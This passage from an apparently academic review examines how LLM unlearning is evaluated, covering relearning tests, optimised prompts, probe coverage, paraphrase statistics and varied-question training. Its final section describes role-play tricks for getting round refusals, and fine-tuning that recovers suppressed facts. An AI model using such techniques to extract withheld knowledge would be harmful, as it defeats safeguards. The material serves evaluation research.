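Besides asking questions, some tests train the unlearned model further, or place specially optimised text before each question, to see whether the forgotten material returns. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that such tests can put knowledge into the model and then count it as residual knowledge.

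Their first experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it cannot have known TOFU's invented authors. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of the 200 authors, then trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never seen their answers.

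Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental regularities in TOFU that make facts about one author useful for guessing facts about another. The training may also have taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions. Their argument also depends on no author appearing in both sets. They say the questions are about distinct people, but with ten questions per author, a random split would not ensure this. In any case, the increase cannot come from knowledge that survived unlearning, because no unlearning took place.

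This weakens evidence from relearning experiments that use multiple-choice questions. It weakens Yoon and colleagues' result much less, because there, training on other people's names brought back full names such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could not guess from any regularity in the data. Giving a reference model the same further training would settle most doubtful cases, since anything it learns must come from the test.

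The second experiment concerns optimised text. In earlier work, placing a 100-token string before each question raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions about hazardous biology. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so specifying the correct option for 55% of the questions takes roughly 1,430 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can carry about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues conclude that the string might have contained enough information to supply the answers itself.

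The calculation shows only that the string had room for the answers. Fewer than ten questions were used to optimise it, so most of the answers would have had to come from somewhere else. To test the idea directly, the researchers first trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the test questions until it had memorised them. They used this model to optimise a string, then gave the string to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

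A tester who saw this increase after unlearning would probably take it for recovered knowledge. The string may have carried answers from one model to the other, as Feng and colleagues suggest. It may also have helped the original model use what it already knew, or choose letters more effectively. In either case, the proper comparison is with a model that has not unlearned anything and receives the same text.

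Ordinary paraphrases carry far less information and are not optimised to produce the answer. Singh and colleagues place unrelated questions and answers before half of their probes. This added text carries a little more information, but it seems to make little difference. The original Llama model revealed 71% of the facts in answer to paraphrases alone and 72% with the added text.

### Results that depend on the answer format

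Feng and colleagues also found that the same optimised text could succeed or fail depending on the answer format. Accuracy on the biology questions was 53.9% when they took the most probable letter from A to D, but 26.3% when they looked at the text of the answer. They conclude that the higher score may overstate the model's knowledge.

The two figures may need different baselines. Guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so 53.9% corresponds to knowing about 39% of the answers and guessing the rest. If the model wrote its answers freely, guessing would give close to zero, and 26.3% would be substantial. Feng and colleagues describe the task this way, but elsewhere they define a text-based score in which the model ranks the four supplied answers. On that score, 26.3% would be barely better than chance.

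The effect of further training also depended on how the researchers scored answers. Further training restored the unlearned models' accuracy to about the original level when answers were scored by letter, but accuracy did not recover in the same way when they were scored by the probability of the answer's text, especially after NPO. Models also relearned from fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the data used for unlearning.

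The format can even change which method looks better. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that would make a 7-billion-parameter model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough. When the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, RMU and NPO both reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to be the most probable of all possible tokens, both reduced the rate substantially. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the rate but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

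The researchers recommend that evaluators estimate how much information a test adds, state it as an "injection budget", and hold competing tests to the same limit. They acknowledge that current ways of counting this information are crude. They also recommend reporting leakage separately for each answer format and considering how people will use the model. If a model will answer users in sentences, evaluators should test it on answers written in sentences, even if multiple-choice questions are easier to score.

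Their third recommendation is to include tests for memorised text. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a much longer passage from the forget set, unlearning has failed, because the prompt is too short to have supplied the passage. Failure to reproduce the passage is much weaker evidence that unlearning worked, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular sentence that states it.

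## Which facts and wordings a probe set covers

Even with fair questions and a judge that makes no mistakes, a probe set can miss knowledge the model still has. It may contain no questions about some facts, and too few wordings of the questions about others to elicit them. A probe set can have good coverage of facts but poor coverage of wordings, or the reverse.

Suppose a model should have forgotten four facts about the fictional novelist Ana Ruiz, and two testers can each ask four questions. Tester A asks one direct question about each fact. Tester B uses all four questions to ask about her birthplace, wording each one differently.

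| Fact | Direct | Paraphrase | Reverse | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | A, B | B | B | B |
| Genre | A | – | – | – |
| First prize | A | – | – | – |
| Father's job | A | – | – | – |

Each tester fills 4 of the 16 cells, so a single coverage figure would be 25% for both, even though A asks about all four facts in one way and B asks about a single fact in four ways. If the model still reveals the prize in answer to an indirect question, both testers will miss it.

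TOFU resembles tester A because it covers many facts with one wording each. SUITE is closer to tester B because it covers fewer facts and asks many questions about each.

### Turning a text into a list of facts

Listing the facts is easy in TOFU because the forget set already consists of questions and answers. A developer who has to remove a year of news articles or a series of novels has no such list. MUSE, an unlearning benchmark from 2024, uses only 100 questions to test whether a model has forgotten BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books.

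Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, present LUCID, a program that builds a much larger test in three steps:

1. It converts the forget text and the retain text into knowledge graphs. It works out whom or what each pronoun refers to, then writes each fact as a triple, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School).
2. It deletes every triple from the forget graph that also occurs in the retain graph, because the model should keep those facts.
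3. It gives each remaining triple and its source passage to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which writes questions and answers. The passage must contain the answer, and the question must have only one.

| Text | Facts in the forget text | Facts left after step 2 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 16,912 | 69,609 |
| Books | 41,123 | 27,254 | 111,855 |

This makes about four questions per fact. Jiang and colleagues score each question separately rather than combining the four into a worst-case score, so LUCID mainly improves the coverage of facts.

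The list also contains errors. When the researchers checked 100 passages from each text by hand, only 76% of the news triples and 61% of the book triples were accurate. The generated answers were more accurate, and 91% of the news answers and 84% of the book answers matched the passage. At those rates, about 6,000 of the news questions and 18,000 of the book questions have a wrong stored answer. A model that answers one of these correctly will usually appear to have forgotten the fact.

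Jiang and colleagues used the graphs to estimate how much of the text MUSE covers. They counted a fact as covered if both of its names appeared in MUSE's questions. By this rule, MUSE covers 0.78% of the facts in the news articles and 7.11% of those in the books. For the books, that means 100 questions cover 2,922 facts, which is possible only because the same names recur in many facts. If each question tests one fact, coverage of the books is about 0.24%.

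An average can be accurate even when the probe set covers few of the facts. A random sample of 100 facts is enough to estimate the share a model has retained to within about 10 percentage points, whether the text contains a thousand facts or a million. But a language model that writes questions about a passage does not sample at random, and may favour the most prominent facts. Even with a perfect sample, the average does not show whether the model still reveals a particular person's address.

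### What the larger audit found

The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model using two criteria. The stricter one requires the reply to contain every word of the stored answer. The other uses a second model to decide whether the reply means the same thing as the stored answer.

Before unlearning, the model passed the word criterion on 33 of MUSE's questions about the news articles and on 4,688 of LUCID's. Jiang and colleagues call this a 142-fold increase in detection power, but LUCID asks nearly 700 times as many questions. The model passed a smaller share of LUCID's questions than of MUSE's by the word criterion (6.7% against 33%), but a larger share by the meaning criterion (33.9% against 19%).

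A more useful comparison is how far the number of correct replies fell after unlearning. The table shows this fall as a percentage for the news articles. A negative number means correct replies increased. "Output penalty" means the method also keeps the model's output on the retain set close to the original.

| Method | Words, MUSE | Words, LUCID | Meaning, MUSE | Meaning, LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
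| Gradient ascent with output penalty | 45 | 21 | 84 | 8 |
| NPO with output penalty | 42 | 19 | 68 | 9 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 18 | 5 | 32 | 1 |
| Task vectors | 0 | −4 | 47 | −1 |

All four methods look better on MUSE than on LUCID. MUSE's results for meaning are rough because the model gave only 19 correct replies before unlearning, so each one changes the result by about five points. Still, the difference between a fall of 84% on MUSE and 8% on LUCID is too large to be due to chance alone. The methods rank in the same order on the word criterion in both tests, so the larger audit changes how successful they appear more than which one appears best.

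The small drops on LUCID do not prove that the methods failed, because Jiang and colleagues did not test a reference model. In one of their examples, the unlearned model still gives 1472 as the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. Llama could have learned this from many other texts.

Suppose a model that had never read the news articles would pass the meaning criterion on 30% of LUCID's questions, through guesses and general knowledge. Training on the articles would then have raised the score by 3.9 points, to 33.9%. Gradient ascent lowered it to 31.1%, which would have removed 72% of that gain.

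Removing shared facts deals with part of this problem. With these facts left in, Jiang and colleagues' news test had 126,224 questions. After gradient ascent, the model passed the meaning criterion on 54% of the questions about shared facts and 31% of the others. Counting the shared facts would therefore have made unlearning look less effective than it was. The paper says at one point that such facts make unlearning look more effective, but its own figures show the opposite.

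The filter removes only triples that match exactly. If a character is "Harry" in the forget text and "Harry Potter" in the retain text, a shared fact can stay in the test. Identical triples can also mean different things in their passages, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so the filter may remove facts that the model should have forgotten. It also doesn't account for anything the model learned outside the two texts, which is a serious gap for books as widely discussed as Harry Potter.

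### Facts missing from the request

LUCID requires the text that the model should forget. People who request deletion often don't have that text, and they can't see what the model has learned about them. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a deletion request leaves out some of this information.

They taught a Llama-2-7B model ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors, along with facts about the other 180. They then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answers had changed as follows:

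| Facts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| Not requested, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| Other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

The omitted facts lost barely more probability than facts about unrelated people, so most of their decline came from general damage to the model. A probe set made from the unlearning request would leave out the same facts, and so would miss half of what the model had learned about each author.

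Adding extra facts as a precaution can also cause problems. When Kim and colleagues included in unlearning five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability for other authors fell to 0.412. In a test, such facts do not damage the model, but they make the score too favourable because the model fails those questions whether or not unlearning worked.

Kim and colleagues therefore get the list from the model itself. They give it only a person's name and ask it to recall everything about that person, including less common details. They do this five times because one reply rarely includes every fact the model can produce. GPT-4o divides the replies into single facts and chooses some for a follow-up question. For instance, if a reply mentions a book, the follow-up may be about when it was published. The researchers then turn the facts into questions, ask the model each one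 five times, and drop those whose answers are too inconsistent.

They compared the resulting lists with the 400 TOFU questions that the model had learned about the 20 authors. Recall is the share of the 400 that a list includes, and precision is the share of the list that matches one of the 400.

| Source of the list | Questions | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers recalled freely by a language model | 392 | 17.7 | 9.4 |
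| Procedure from an earlier benchmark, RWKU | 4,000 | 15.8 | 25.8 |
| Five requests | 634 | 34.5 | 17.8 |
| Five requests and follow-ups | 757 | 37.5 | 22.7 |
| The same, after the consistency check | 300 | 37.8 | 43.0 |

The RWKU procedure produced the most questions but recovered the fewest facts. Many of its questions are broad, such as one about how an author's style developed over his career. The number of questions in a probe set is therefore a poor guide to its coverage.

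Follow-ups raised recall by three percentage points, or about 12 of the 400 questions. The best list matched only 38% of the questions, although the model could answer nearly all 400 when asked directly. That figure understates the list's coverage, because TOFU often puts several facts into one answer and the comparison gives no partial credit. Kim and colleagues found that the list contained at least one part of the answer for more than half of the missed questions. The list therefore covers at least 69% of the questions in full or in part.

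The procedure determines what to unlearn, but researchers could also build a probe set by running it before unlearning. They would need to check the answers, since a model can repeat the same false claim five times. They would still miss facts that the model reveals only when a question mentions something specific.

### Text that is close in meaning

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, look beyond the listed facts and test whether unlearning a text also affects new sentences close to it in meaning.

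To create these sentences, they train a copy of the original model further on the forget text. They then repeatedly rephrase sentences, favouring words that this training made more probable while moving the sentence away from the forget text in the model's internal representation. They keep a result only if training made it clearly more probable, it is far enough from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget text, and it is fluent. About 100 such sentences are enough.

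The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of text: a fantasy novel, toxic comments, and material related to biological weapons. They unlearned each text with NPO and RMU, then applied seven measures of whether a model still recognises a text, such as the probability it assigns to the sentences. This gave 126 comparisons between the new sentences and the forget text.

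In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. The new sentences appeared less forgotten in 68 of these and more forgotten in nine. Gaps this large occurred in 38 of the 42 comparisons for the novel, 22 for the weapons material, and 17 for the toxic comments.

These measures score whole sentences rather than answers, so they do not show that anyone could extract a particular fact from the model. The sentences also come from a language model, and such models tend to assign higher probability to their own writing than to a novelist's. Some of the gap may therefore have existed before unlearning, but Jia and colleagues had no reference model with which to check this.

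It is also debatable whether the model should have forgotten the new sentences. In an earlier trial, Jia and colleagues trained a model on 12 novels and their fan fiction, then made it unlearn one novel. Fan fiction based on that novel often appeared not to have been forgotten, especially where it differed most from the original. But the fan fiction was not in the forget set, so a reference model trained without the novel would still have learned many of the same characters and events from the fan fiction.

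Jia and colleagues reply that the answer depends on why someone wants the material removed. They consider tests like theirs suitable for safety and copyright, but not for deleting exact personal data. The case is strongest for safety, because if a developer wants a model to be unable to help with biological weapons, it does not matter which document the help came from. For a novel, the developer has to decide whether to stop the model from reciting the text or to remove its knowledge of the story, and the two aims call for different lists of facts.

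### Measuring the variety of questions

After choosing the facts, researchers need to know how varied their questions are. Qian and colleagues report two measures for their benchmark, self-BLEU and answer entropy.

BLEU measures how many short word sequences one text shares with others, usually sequences of one to four words. Self-BLEU compares each question with all the other questions in the set and averages the results:

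self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ BLEU(qᵢ, all other questions),

where N is the number of questions. A score of 1 means that the questions are identical, and lower scores mean more varied wording. "Which prize did Ana Ruiz win for her first novel?" and the same question with "award" in place of "prize" score about 0.78.

Answer entropy measures how evenly a probe set's questions are spread across different answers. Wei and colleagues used the same entropy to measure a model's uncertainty, but here it is calculated from the share of questions that have each answer. Four questions with four different answers have an entropy of 2 bits, and four with the same answer have an entropy of 0. A set of reverse questions that all have the answer "Challenger" would also score 0, however varied its wording.

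Qian and colleagues built their questions from two sources: MQuAKE, a collection of questions about facts from Wikidata, and the Harry Potter books.

| Questions | Self-BLEU | Answer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, original | 0.506 | 5.49 |
| MQuAKE, new | 0.285 | 6.85 |
| Books, original | 0.158 | 6.27 |
| Books, new | 0.256 | 8.01 |

The new MQuAKE questions share far fewer word sequences with one another than the originals do. Their answers are also more varied, equivalent to a set of about 115 equally common answers, up from 45. The new questions about the books also have more varied answers, but their wording is more similar, which Qian and colleagues attribute to characters and places that recur across questions.

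Neither measure shows how many ways the benchmark asks for each fact. GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases for each pair of linked facts, but the researchers kept only one. Self-BLEU here compares questions about different facts, so it can be low just because the questions contain different names. To measure how well the benchmark covers different wordings, researchers would have to calculate Self-BLEU separately for each fact's questions.

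Even questions with very different wording may not give the model different ways to reach the fact. If a model reacts to the name "Challenger", as the RMU model did on SUITE, it might fail 15 questions that share hardly any other words, because each contains the name.

Questions with almost the same wording can also get different answers. Qian and colleagues took questions that their unlearned models had failed and repeated the key words in them. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this recovered 51.9% of the suppressed single-fact answers after gradient ascent, 30.9% after NPO and 12.9% after task vectors. Self-BLEU would rate the two versions of each question as close copies.

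A more direct check is to test whether different wordings succeed and fail on the same facts. If two wordings always give the same result, the second adds no information, even if it looks different.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a tester asks for a fact in 15 ways and the model never reveals it. Other wordings might still work. Let s be the share of all possible wordings that bring the fact out. If the tester chooses n wordings independently and at random, the probability that they all fail is

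(1 − s)ⁿ.

To find the largest s that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for s:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 15, s is about 0.18, so the model could still reveal the fact in reply to about 18% of wordings. If the true share were higher, 15 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Wordings tried, all unsuccessful | Share that could still work (%) |
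|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 5 | 45 |
| 15 | 18 |
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 90 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 1.0 |

For larger numbers, the limit is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many questions.

Testing many facts gives a more precise estimate of the average than of any one fact. If 100 facts each get 15 random wordings and none of the 1,500 questions elicits the correct answer, the average share of wordings that would elicit it is probably below 0.2%. One of the facts could still be elicited by 18% of its wordings.

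The calculation also assumes that each wording either works or fails, but the same wording can work on one attempt and fail on another. Researchers often record only the model's most probable reply. When Qian and colleagues instead randomly sampled five replies to each question from the Llama model, they recovered 42.4% of the single-fact answers suppressed by gradient ascent and 49.2% of those suppressed by NPO. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, since the model had five attempts and there was no reference model for comparison.

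Machine-written paraphrases are weaker evidence than the table suggests because they are not independent or random. A language model that has to preserve the meaning will usually keep the subject's name and ask for the same thing in complete sentences. Real users misspell names, leave them out, or refer to something earlier in the conversation. If 15 paraphrases all contain a name that triggers the suppression, they amount to one test, and the limit is 95% rather than 18%. If they fall into three groups whose members always succeed or fail together, they amount to three tests, and the limit is 63%.

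More paraphrases of the same kind do not solve this. If a worst-case score stops rising as researchers add paraphrases, that may only mean that more questions of that kind won't recover anything further. A tester with 15 questions could instead ask five direct, five reverse and five indirect ones. If the model fails all five questions of a type, the limit for that type is 45%. That is weaker than the 18% limit from 15 direct questions, but the tester would also have tried the reverse and indirect forms. To reach 18% for all three types, the tester needs 45 questions per fact.

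## Unlearning with varied questions, and what it costs

If an unlearning method suppresses answers only to the kinds of question it trained on, the obvious remedy is to train on more kinds. Yoon and colleagues had some success with this. They rewrote TOFU's full-name questions in different structures, and after that, further training no longer brought the names back. But the rewritten questions still asked for the same thing. A harder test is whether varied training also closes the gaps that reverse and indirect questions expose.

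### Adding reverse questions to the training

Peleg and colleagues ran this test on the Challenger disaster. They had already made a small Llama model unlearn the 25 facts using only direct questions. They then repeated the unlearning with SUITE's training set, which adds reverse questions and a much wider retain set but contains no indirect questions. The test questions stayed the same.

The table gives the percentage of facts that the model revealed after training on direct questions, followed by the percentage after training on SUITE.

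| Method | Any question | Reverse questions | Direct or indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 96 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 28 → 12 |
| PDU | 92 → 36 | 92 → 24 | 24 → 20 |
| GradDiff | 16 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 12 → 4 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 100 → 96 | 80 → 68 |

The worst-case scores in the first column improve greatly for NPO and PDU. Most of the improvement comes from reverse questions, which were now included in the unlearning training. These questions may also be unusually easy to suppress, because a model can fail nearly all of them just by not naming the Challenger.

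Indirect questions are a stricter test because neither training set contains any, and the gains on them are smaller. With either NPO or PDU, training on direct questions left three facts that indirect questions elicited but direct questions did not. Training on SUITE still left one such fact with NPO and two with PDU.

After unlearning with RMU, the model revealed every fact in both cases. Peleg and colleagues tried several RMU settings, and the most aggressive lowered the worst-case score only to 76%. That setting also cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 58% to 23.5%, which is no better than guessing.

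### The method, the data and the settings

Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters at least as much as the choice of method. The NPO results support this conclusion, since NPO seems to fail with one training set and nearly succeed with the other. But the two training sets differ in more than the variety of their forget questions, so the comparison cannot show how much the reverse questions contributed.

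SUITE differs in part by pairing each forget question with a retain question of the same form. A question about how many seconds the Challenger flew might appear alongside one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The model must lose the first answer and keep the second, so it cannot use the form of the question as a cue to fail.

When the researchers kept the SUITE questions but removed the pairing, the worst-case score rose from 12 to 28% with NPO, from 36 to 72% with PDU, and from 4 to 40% with GradDiff. GradDiff's 40% is worse than the 16% it reached after training on direct questions alone, so varied questions did not guarantee better forgetting. Much of PDU's improvement depended on the pairing.

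The training settings matter too. With SUITE, JensUn left 96% of the facts accessible at one learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) and none at twice that rate. GradDiff's score ranged from 0 to 68% as the weight on the retain set changed. Peleg and colleagues chose SUITE's settings using the same Challenger questions as in the final comparison, but used a narrower test to tune the models trained on direct questions. This gave SUITE an advantage, although it is unlikely to account for a drop as large as NPO's.

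The other three SUITE topics are a fairer test because the researchers did not tune the Llama settings on them. The researchers made the model unlearn all four topics one after another, always with SUITE's training questions. When asked reverse questions about the Salem witch trials, the model still revealed 80% of the facts after unlearning with NPO, 72% with GradDiff and 60% with PDU, even though the training for all three methods had included reverse questions about the trials.

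Unlearning two more topics afterwards may have brought back some of this knowledge. But even when the model unlearned all four topics together, reverse questions still revealed 23 to 46% of the facts with these methods. NPO's excellent result on the Challenger is therefore a poor guide to how well varied training works on other topics.

The choice of method can matter just as much, even with the same data. JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues propose, trains the model to refuse in a full sentence. In half of the training examples, the refusal directly follows the question. In the other half, the refusal comes after part of the true answer, so the model learns to stop even after it has begun to reveal the fact.

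JensUn++ left none of the Challenger facts accessible. When the researchers always placed the refusal directly after the question, the share of accessible facts rose to 48%, even though the model had learned its training examples almost perfectly. Those examples included the same direct and reverse questions in the same wordings. A model can evidently learn to refuse a varied set of questions and still answer others about the same facts.

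### More wordings and longer training

Adding more wordings of one kind of question seems to help less than adding a new kind of question. The Llama model trained on 16 wordings of each direct question still answered 92% of the reverse questions after NPO. But more wordings can produce good results on other paraphrases.

In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues trained every method on five paraphrases of each question for 10 epochs (passes through the data). They then tested on new paraphrases of the LPF questions. The Llama model's worst-case score fell from 76% to 2% with GradDiff and 6% with NPO, but only to 32% with SimNPO.

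To see whether such results last, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on data unrelated to the facts, both after the usual 200 unlearning steps and after 400. The table shows the worst-case scores. KL-Div is a variant of JensUn that measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.

| Method | After 200 steps (%) | Then fine-tuned (%) | After 400 steps (%) | Then fine-tuned (%) |
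|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 1 | 48 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 40 | 2 | 43 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

After unlearning with GradDiff, the model failed even on paraphrases it had never seen, but training it on unrelated data restored about two thirds of its original score. That data could not have taught the model the facts, so the facts must have survived unlearning. Doubling the number of unlearning steps barely changed this recovery and made the model less useful. GradDiff's score for general answers fell from 0.22 to 0.15, on a scale where 0.5 means equal quality to the original model's answers.

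Longer training did help JensUn in a harder test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set, which covers related historical events. This raised JensUn's worst-case score to 23% for the model unlearned for 200 steps, but only to 3% for the one unlearned for 400. GradDiff's score was 53% in both cases. At least for these small models, whether longer training makes forgetting more durable therefore depends on the method.

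### Questions that share a word with the forget set

A forget set can teach a model to fail on too many questions as well as too few. When Peleg and colleagues trained on direct questions, the word "Challenger" appeared in the forget set but not in the retain set. The models could therefore treat the word itself as a signal to fail, even in questions about the Dodge Challenger or Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean.

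The original model correctly answered 70% of questions that use words from the forget set in an unrelated sense. After unlearning, accuracy fell to 42% with GradDiff, 56% with RMU, 58% with NPO, and 64% with PDU and JensUn. When asked which ship gave Challenger Deep its name, the original model correctly answered HMS Challenger. After unlearning with JensUn, its answer began with "No" and attributed the name to the lowest point in the ocean.

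Peleg and colleagues looked more closely at ten questions containing the word "Challenger". GradDiff's replies were as consistently broken as RMU's. Six of JensUn's replies had "No" inserted in them, but only two did when the researchers wrote "challenger" in lower case. NPO's answers were usually readable, though two mentioned the shuttle disaster unprompted. PDU's answers were all fluent, so unlearning does not always cause this kind of damage.

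Narrow training caused this damage, and SUITE's wider retain set was meant to prevent it. Across all retain questions, the original model scored 51.1%. GradDiff scored 23.8% after training on direct questions and 45.2% after training on SUITE, while PDU rose from 39.5% to 46.8% and NPO fell slightly from 40.8% to 39.8%. On this topic, better forgetting did not generally cause greater loss of other knowledge, provided that the retain questions also became more varied.

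It is less clear which retain questions provide the protection. When the researchers removed the questions with shared words from JensUn++'s training data, its score on such questions rose from 62% to 68%, a difference of only three questions. Other retain questions mention the shuttle by name, which may have been enough to break the link between the name and the refusal.

Knowledge most closely related to the forgotten topic is still the hardest to preserve. After the model unlearned all four topics with SUITE, its score on questions about the shuttle itself, Steve Jobs's life outside his illness, and Britney Spears's career fell from 44% to between 17 and 39%, depending on the method. The model trained with JensUn++ did best, but it refused to say who went to India with Jobs in 1974. The original model answered this question correctly, and it is unrelated to his medical history.

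### Gibberish and general damage

A model with a low worst-case score may also give unreadable replies. Peleg and colleagues had an LLM judge label the replies to forget questions after the four topics were unlearned. Fourteen people checked a sample, and their verdict differed from the judge's in only 4 of 278 cases. The table shows the share of replies that the judge labeled gibberish.

| Method | Llama, 3 billion (%) | Ministral, 3 billion (%) | Qwen, 9 billion (%) |
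|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| GradDiff | 84.1 | 94.1 | 30.2 |
| PDU | 79.6 | 58.0 | 91.8 |
| JensUn | 77.2 | 73.2 | 91.9 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 12.8 | 30.2 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

JensUn's high figures are surprising for a method that teaches a refusal. Models trained with it often repeated "No" many times. One likely reason is that JensUn cuts the refusal to the length of the original answer, so when that answer is very short, the model is trained on little more than "No".

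The figures show that varied questions do not prevent gibberish. It is unclear whether they cause it, because there is no matching measurement after training on direct questions. JensUn++ avoided gibberish with the same training set, so the problem seems to come from what the methods teach the model to say.

After unlearning with varied questions, the Qwen model revealed only 3% of the target facts with PDU and 5% with NPO, but it also lost a great deal of other knowledge. Its retain scores fell from 52% to about 30% with both methods, and its score on simple general-knowledge questions fell from 89% to 44% with PDU. Its MMLU score fell only from 79.8% to about 78.5% with both methods, probably because picking an option is easier for a damaged model than writing an answer.

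### Unlearning in several languages

The same trade-off appears when researchers vary the language of the forget set. Skow and colleagues tested English-only unlearning on nine models that had learned the TOFU facts in six languages. They also tried unlearning in three of the languages and in all six, stopping at the same 95% removal as in their main language experiment. The loss on retained facts is the average fall in the probability of the correct answer.

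| Languages used for unlearning | Replies revealing the whole fact (%) | Gibberish replies (%) | Loss on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.3 | 3.1 | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6 | 12.9 | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7 | 16.9 | 0.130 |

Later languages helped less than earlier ones. Going from one language to three cut leakage by 35.7 percentage points and raised gibberish by 9.8, while going from three to six cut leakage by only 5.9 points and raised gibberish by 4.0. Some of that last reduction may have come from replies too garbled to reveal anything. From one language to six, however, gibberish rose only a third as much as leakage fell, so it cannot explain most of the improvement.

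The loss on retained facts did not rise steadily with the number of languages. It was practically the same with six languages as with English alone, although Skow and colleagues say that unlearning in every language increases the damage to retained facts. The loss was lower with three languages, but they had picked those combinations for their results, under a limit on retain damage, so a typical set of three would probably have done worse. The gibberish figures are better evidence that unlearning in more languages harms the model.

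Leakage could also fall just because fewer of the tested languages were missing from the training set, and none were missing when all six were used. Skow and colleagues therefore tried every choice of one, two or three training languages and measured the normalised residual only in the languages left out. Averaged over the nine models, it was 0.82 after unlearning in one language, 0.59 after two and 0.36 after three. Each language was left out in some of these tests, so this is good evidence that varied training reduces leakage in languages outside the training set.

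The choice of languages matters a lot. For a Qwen model and a set of languages that included Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, the best three languages left an average residual of 0.34 in the others, and the worst three left 0.66. Combining the languages that work best individually does not reliably give the best results. For Llama, these were English, Spanish and Chinese, and together they left 32.4% of replies revealing the whole fact, compared with 28.5% for three randomly chosen combinations. Their effects may have overlapped. If question types behave similarly, testing each one alone will not identify the best mix for training.

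### When the training questions resemble the test

Once reverse questions are part of the training, success on them shows only that the method works on new examples of a familiar kind, not that forgetting has spread to a new kind of question. This is still useful to a developer who expects reverse questions, but it is little evidence of how the method handles other kinds. If researchers respond to every new weakness by training on the questions that exposed it, scores will improve while the test becomes less able to find the next weakness.

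The simplest way to keep the test separate from training is to have different language models write the wordings for each, as SUITE does. Singh and colleagues used Phi-4-mini for the training wordings and three other models for the test wordings. The two sets are less independent than this suggests, because one of the three was Phi-3.5-mini, an earlier model from the same family, and all the models received the same instructions. There is also a limited number of natural ways to ask who was the first person executed at Salem, so two models can easily write nearly the same question. Comparing the two sets and removing close matches would help.

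A stronger safeguard is to keep a whole question type out of training, as SUITE does with indirect questions. The result then depends on which type the researchers hold back, and a type that resembles the training questions will make forgetting look more general than it is. The language experiment handles this better because each language is left out in at least one run. Researchers could do the same with direct, reverse and indirect questions, though they would have to repeat the unlearning for each combination.

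Choosing settings such as the learning rate by looking at the test questions makes the final score too favourable, even if the method never trains on those questions. Researchers can avoid this by tuning on one topic and reporting results on others. The poor Salem results show how much difference that can make.

### Questions outside both sets

Peleg and colleagues added one more check, using "adversarial" questions that they had not used in training or tuning. Some were in French or Spanish, and others used role-play or similar tricks for getting round a model's refusals. They combined these with the direct, reverse and indirect questions and recalculated the worst-case score. The four topics contain 100 facts in total, so each percentage point is one fact.

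When the models unlearned the topics one after another, the adversarial questions raised the score by only 0 to 2 points across all five methods and all three models. When the models unlearned the topics together, the increase was usually just as small, but it reached 4 points for PDU on Qwen and 5 points for JensUn on Llama, where the score rose from 8% to 13%.

These results count against the strongest form of the view that no probe set is ever enough. About 90 attempts per fact had already found nearly all the facts that several new kinds of question could find. The new questions had room to find more, since most models had stopped revealing well over half of the facts. If every new kind of question had uncovered many more facts, a worst-case score would mean little, because the next tester could always overturn it.

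However, the check was fairly mild. It used French and Spanish, which are among the languages these models handle best, and Skow and colleagues often found the most remaining knowledge in other languages, such as Russian. The tricks were also written in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adjust them to each model's replies. Peleg and colleagues report this check only for models trained on SUITE, so it cannot show whether varied training made the models resistant or the adversarial questions were weak.

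A complete failure to answer also does not prove that the facts are gone. After JensUn++ had removed all four topics together from the Ministral model, its answers revealed none of the facts, even when the questions were adversarial. Peleg and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on SUITE's retain questions, which are not about the forgotten facts, and its answers to direct or indirect questions revealed 21 of the 100 facts. The new training may have made a few of them easier to guess, but probably not all 21. The original score of zero is still reassuring for a company that lets people question a model but not retrain it. It is much less reassuring for a company that publishes the model's parameters, because anyone could then do the same fine-tuning.
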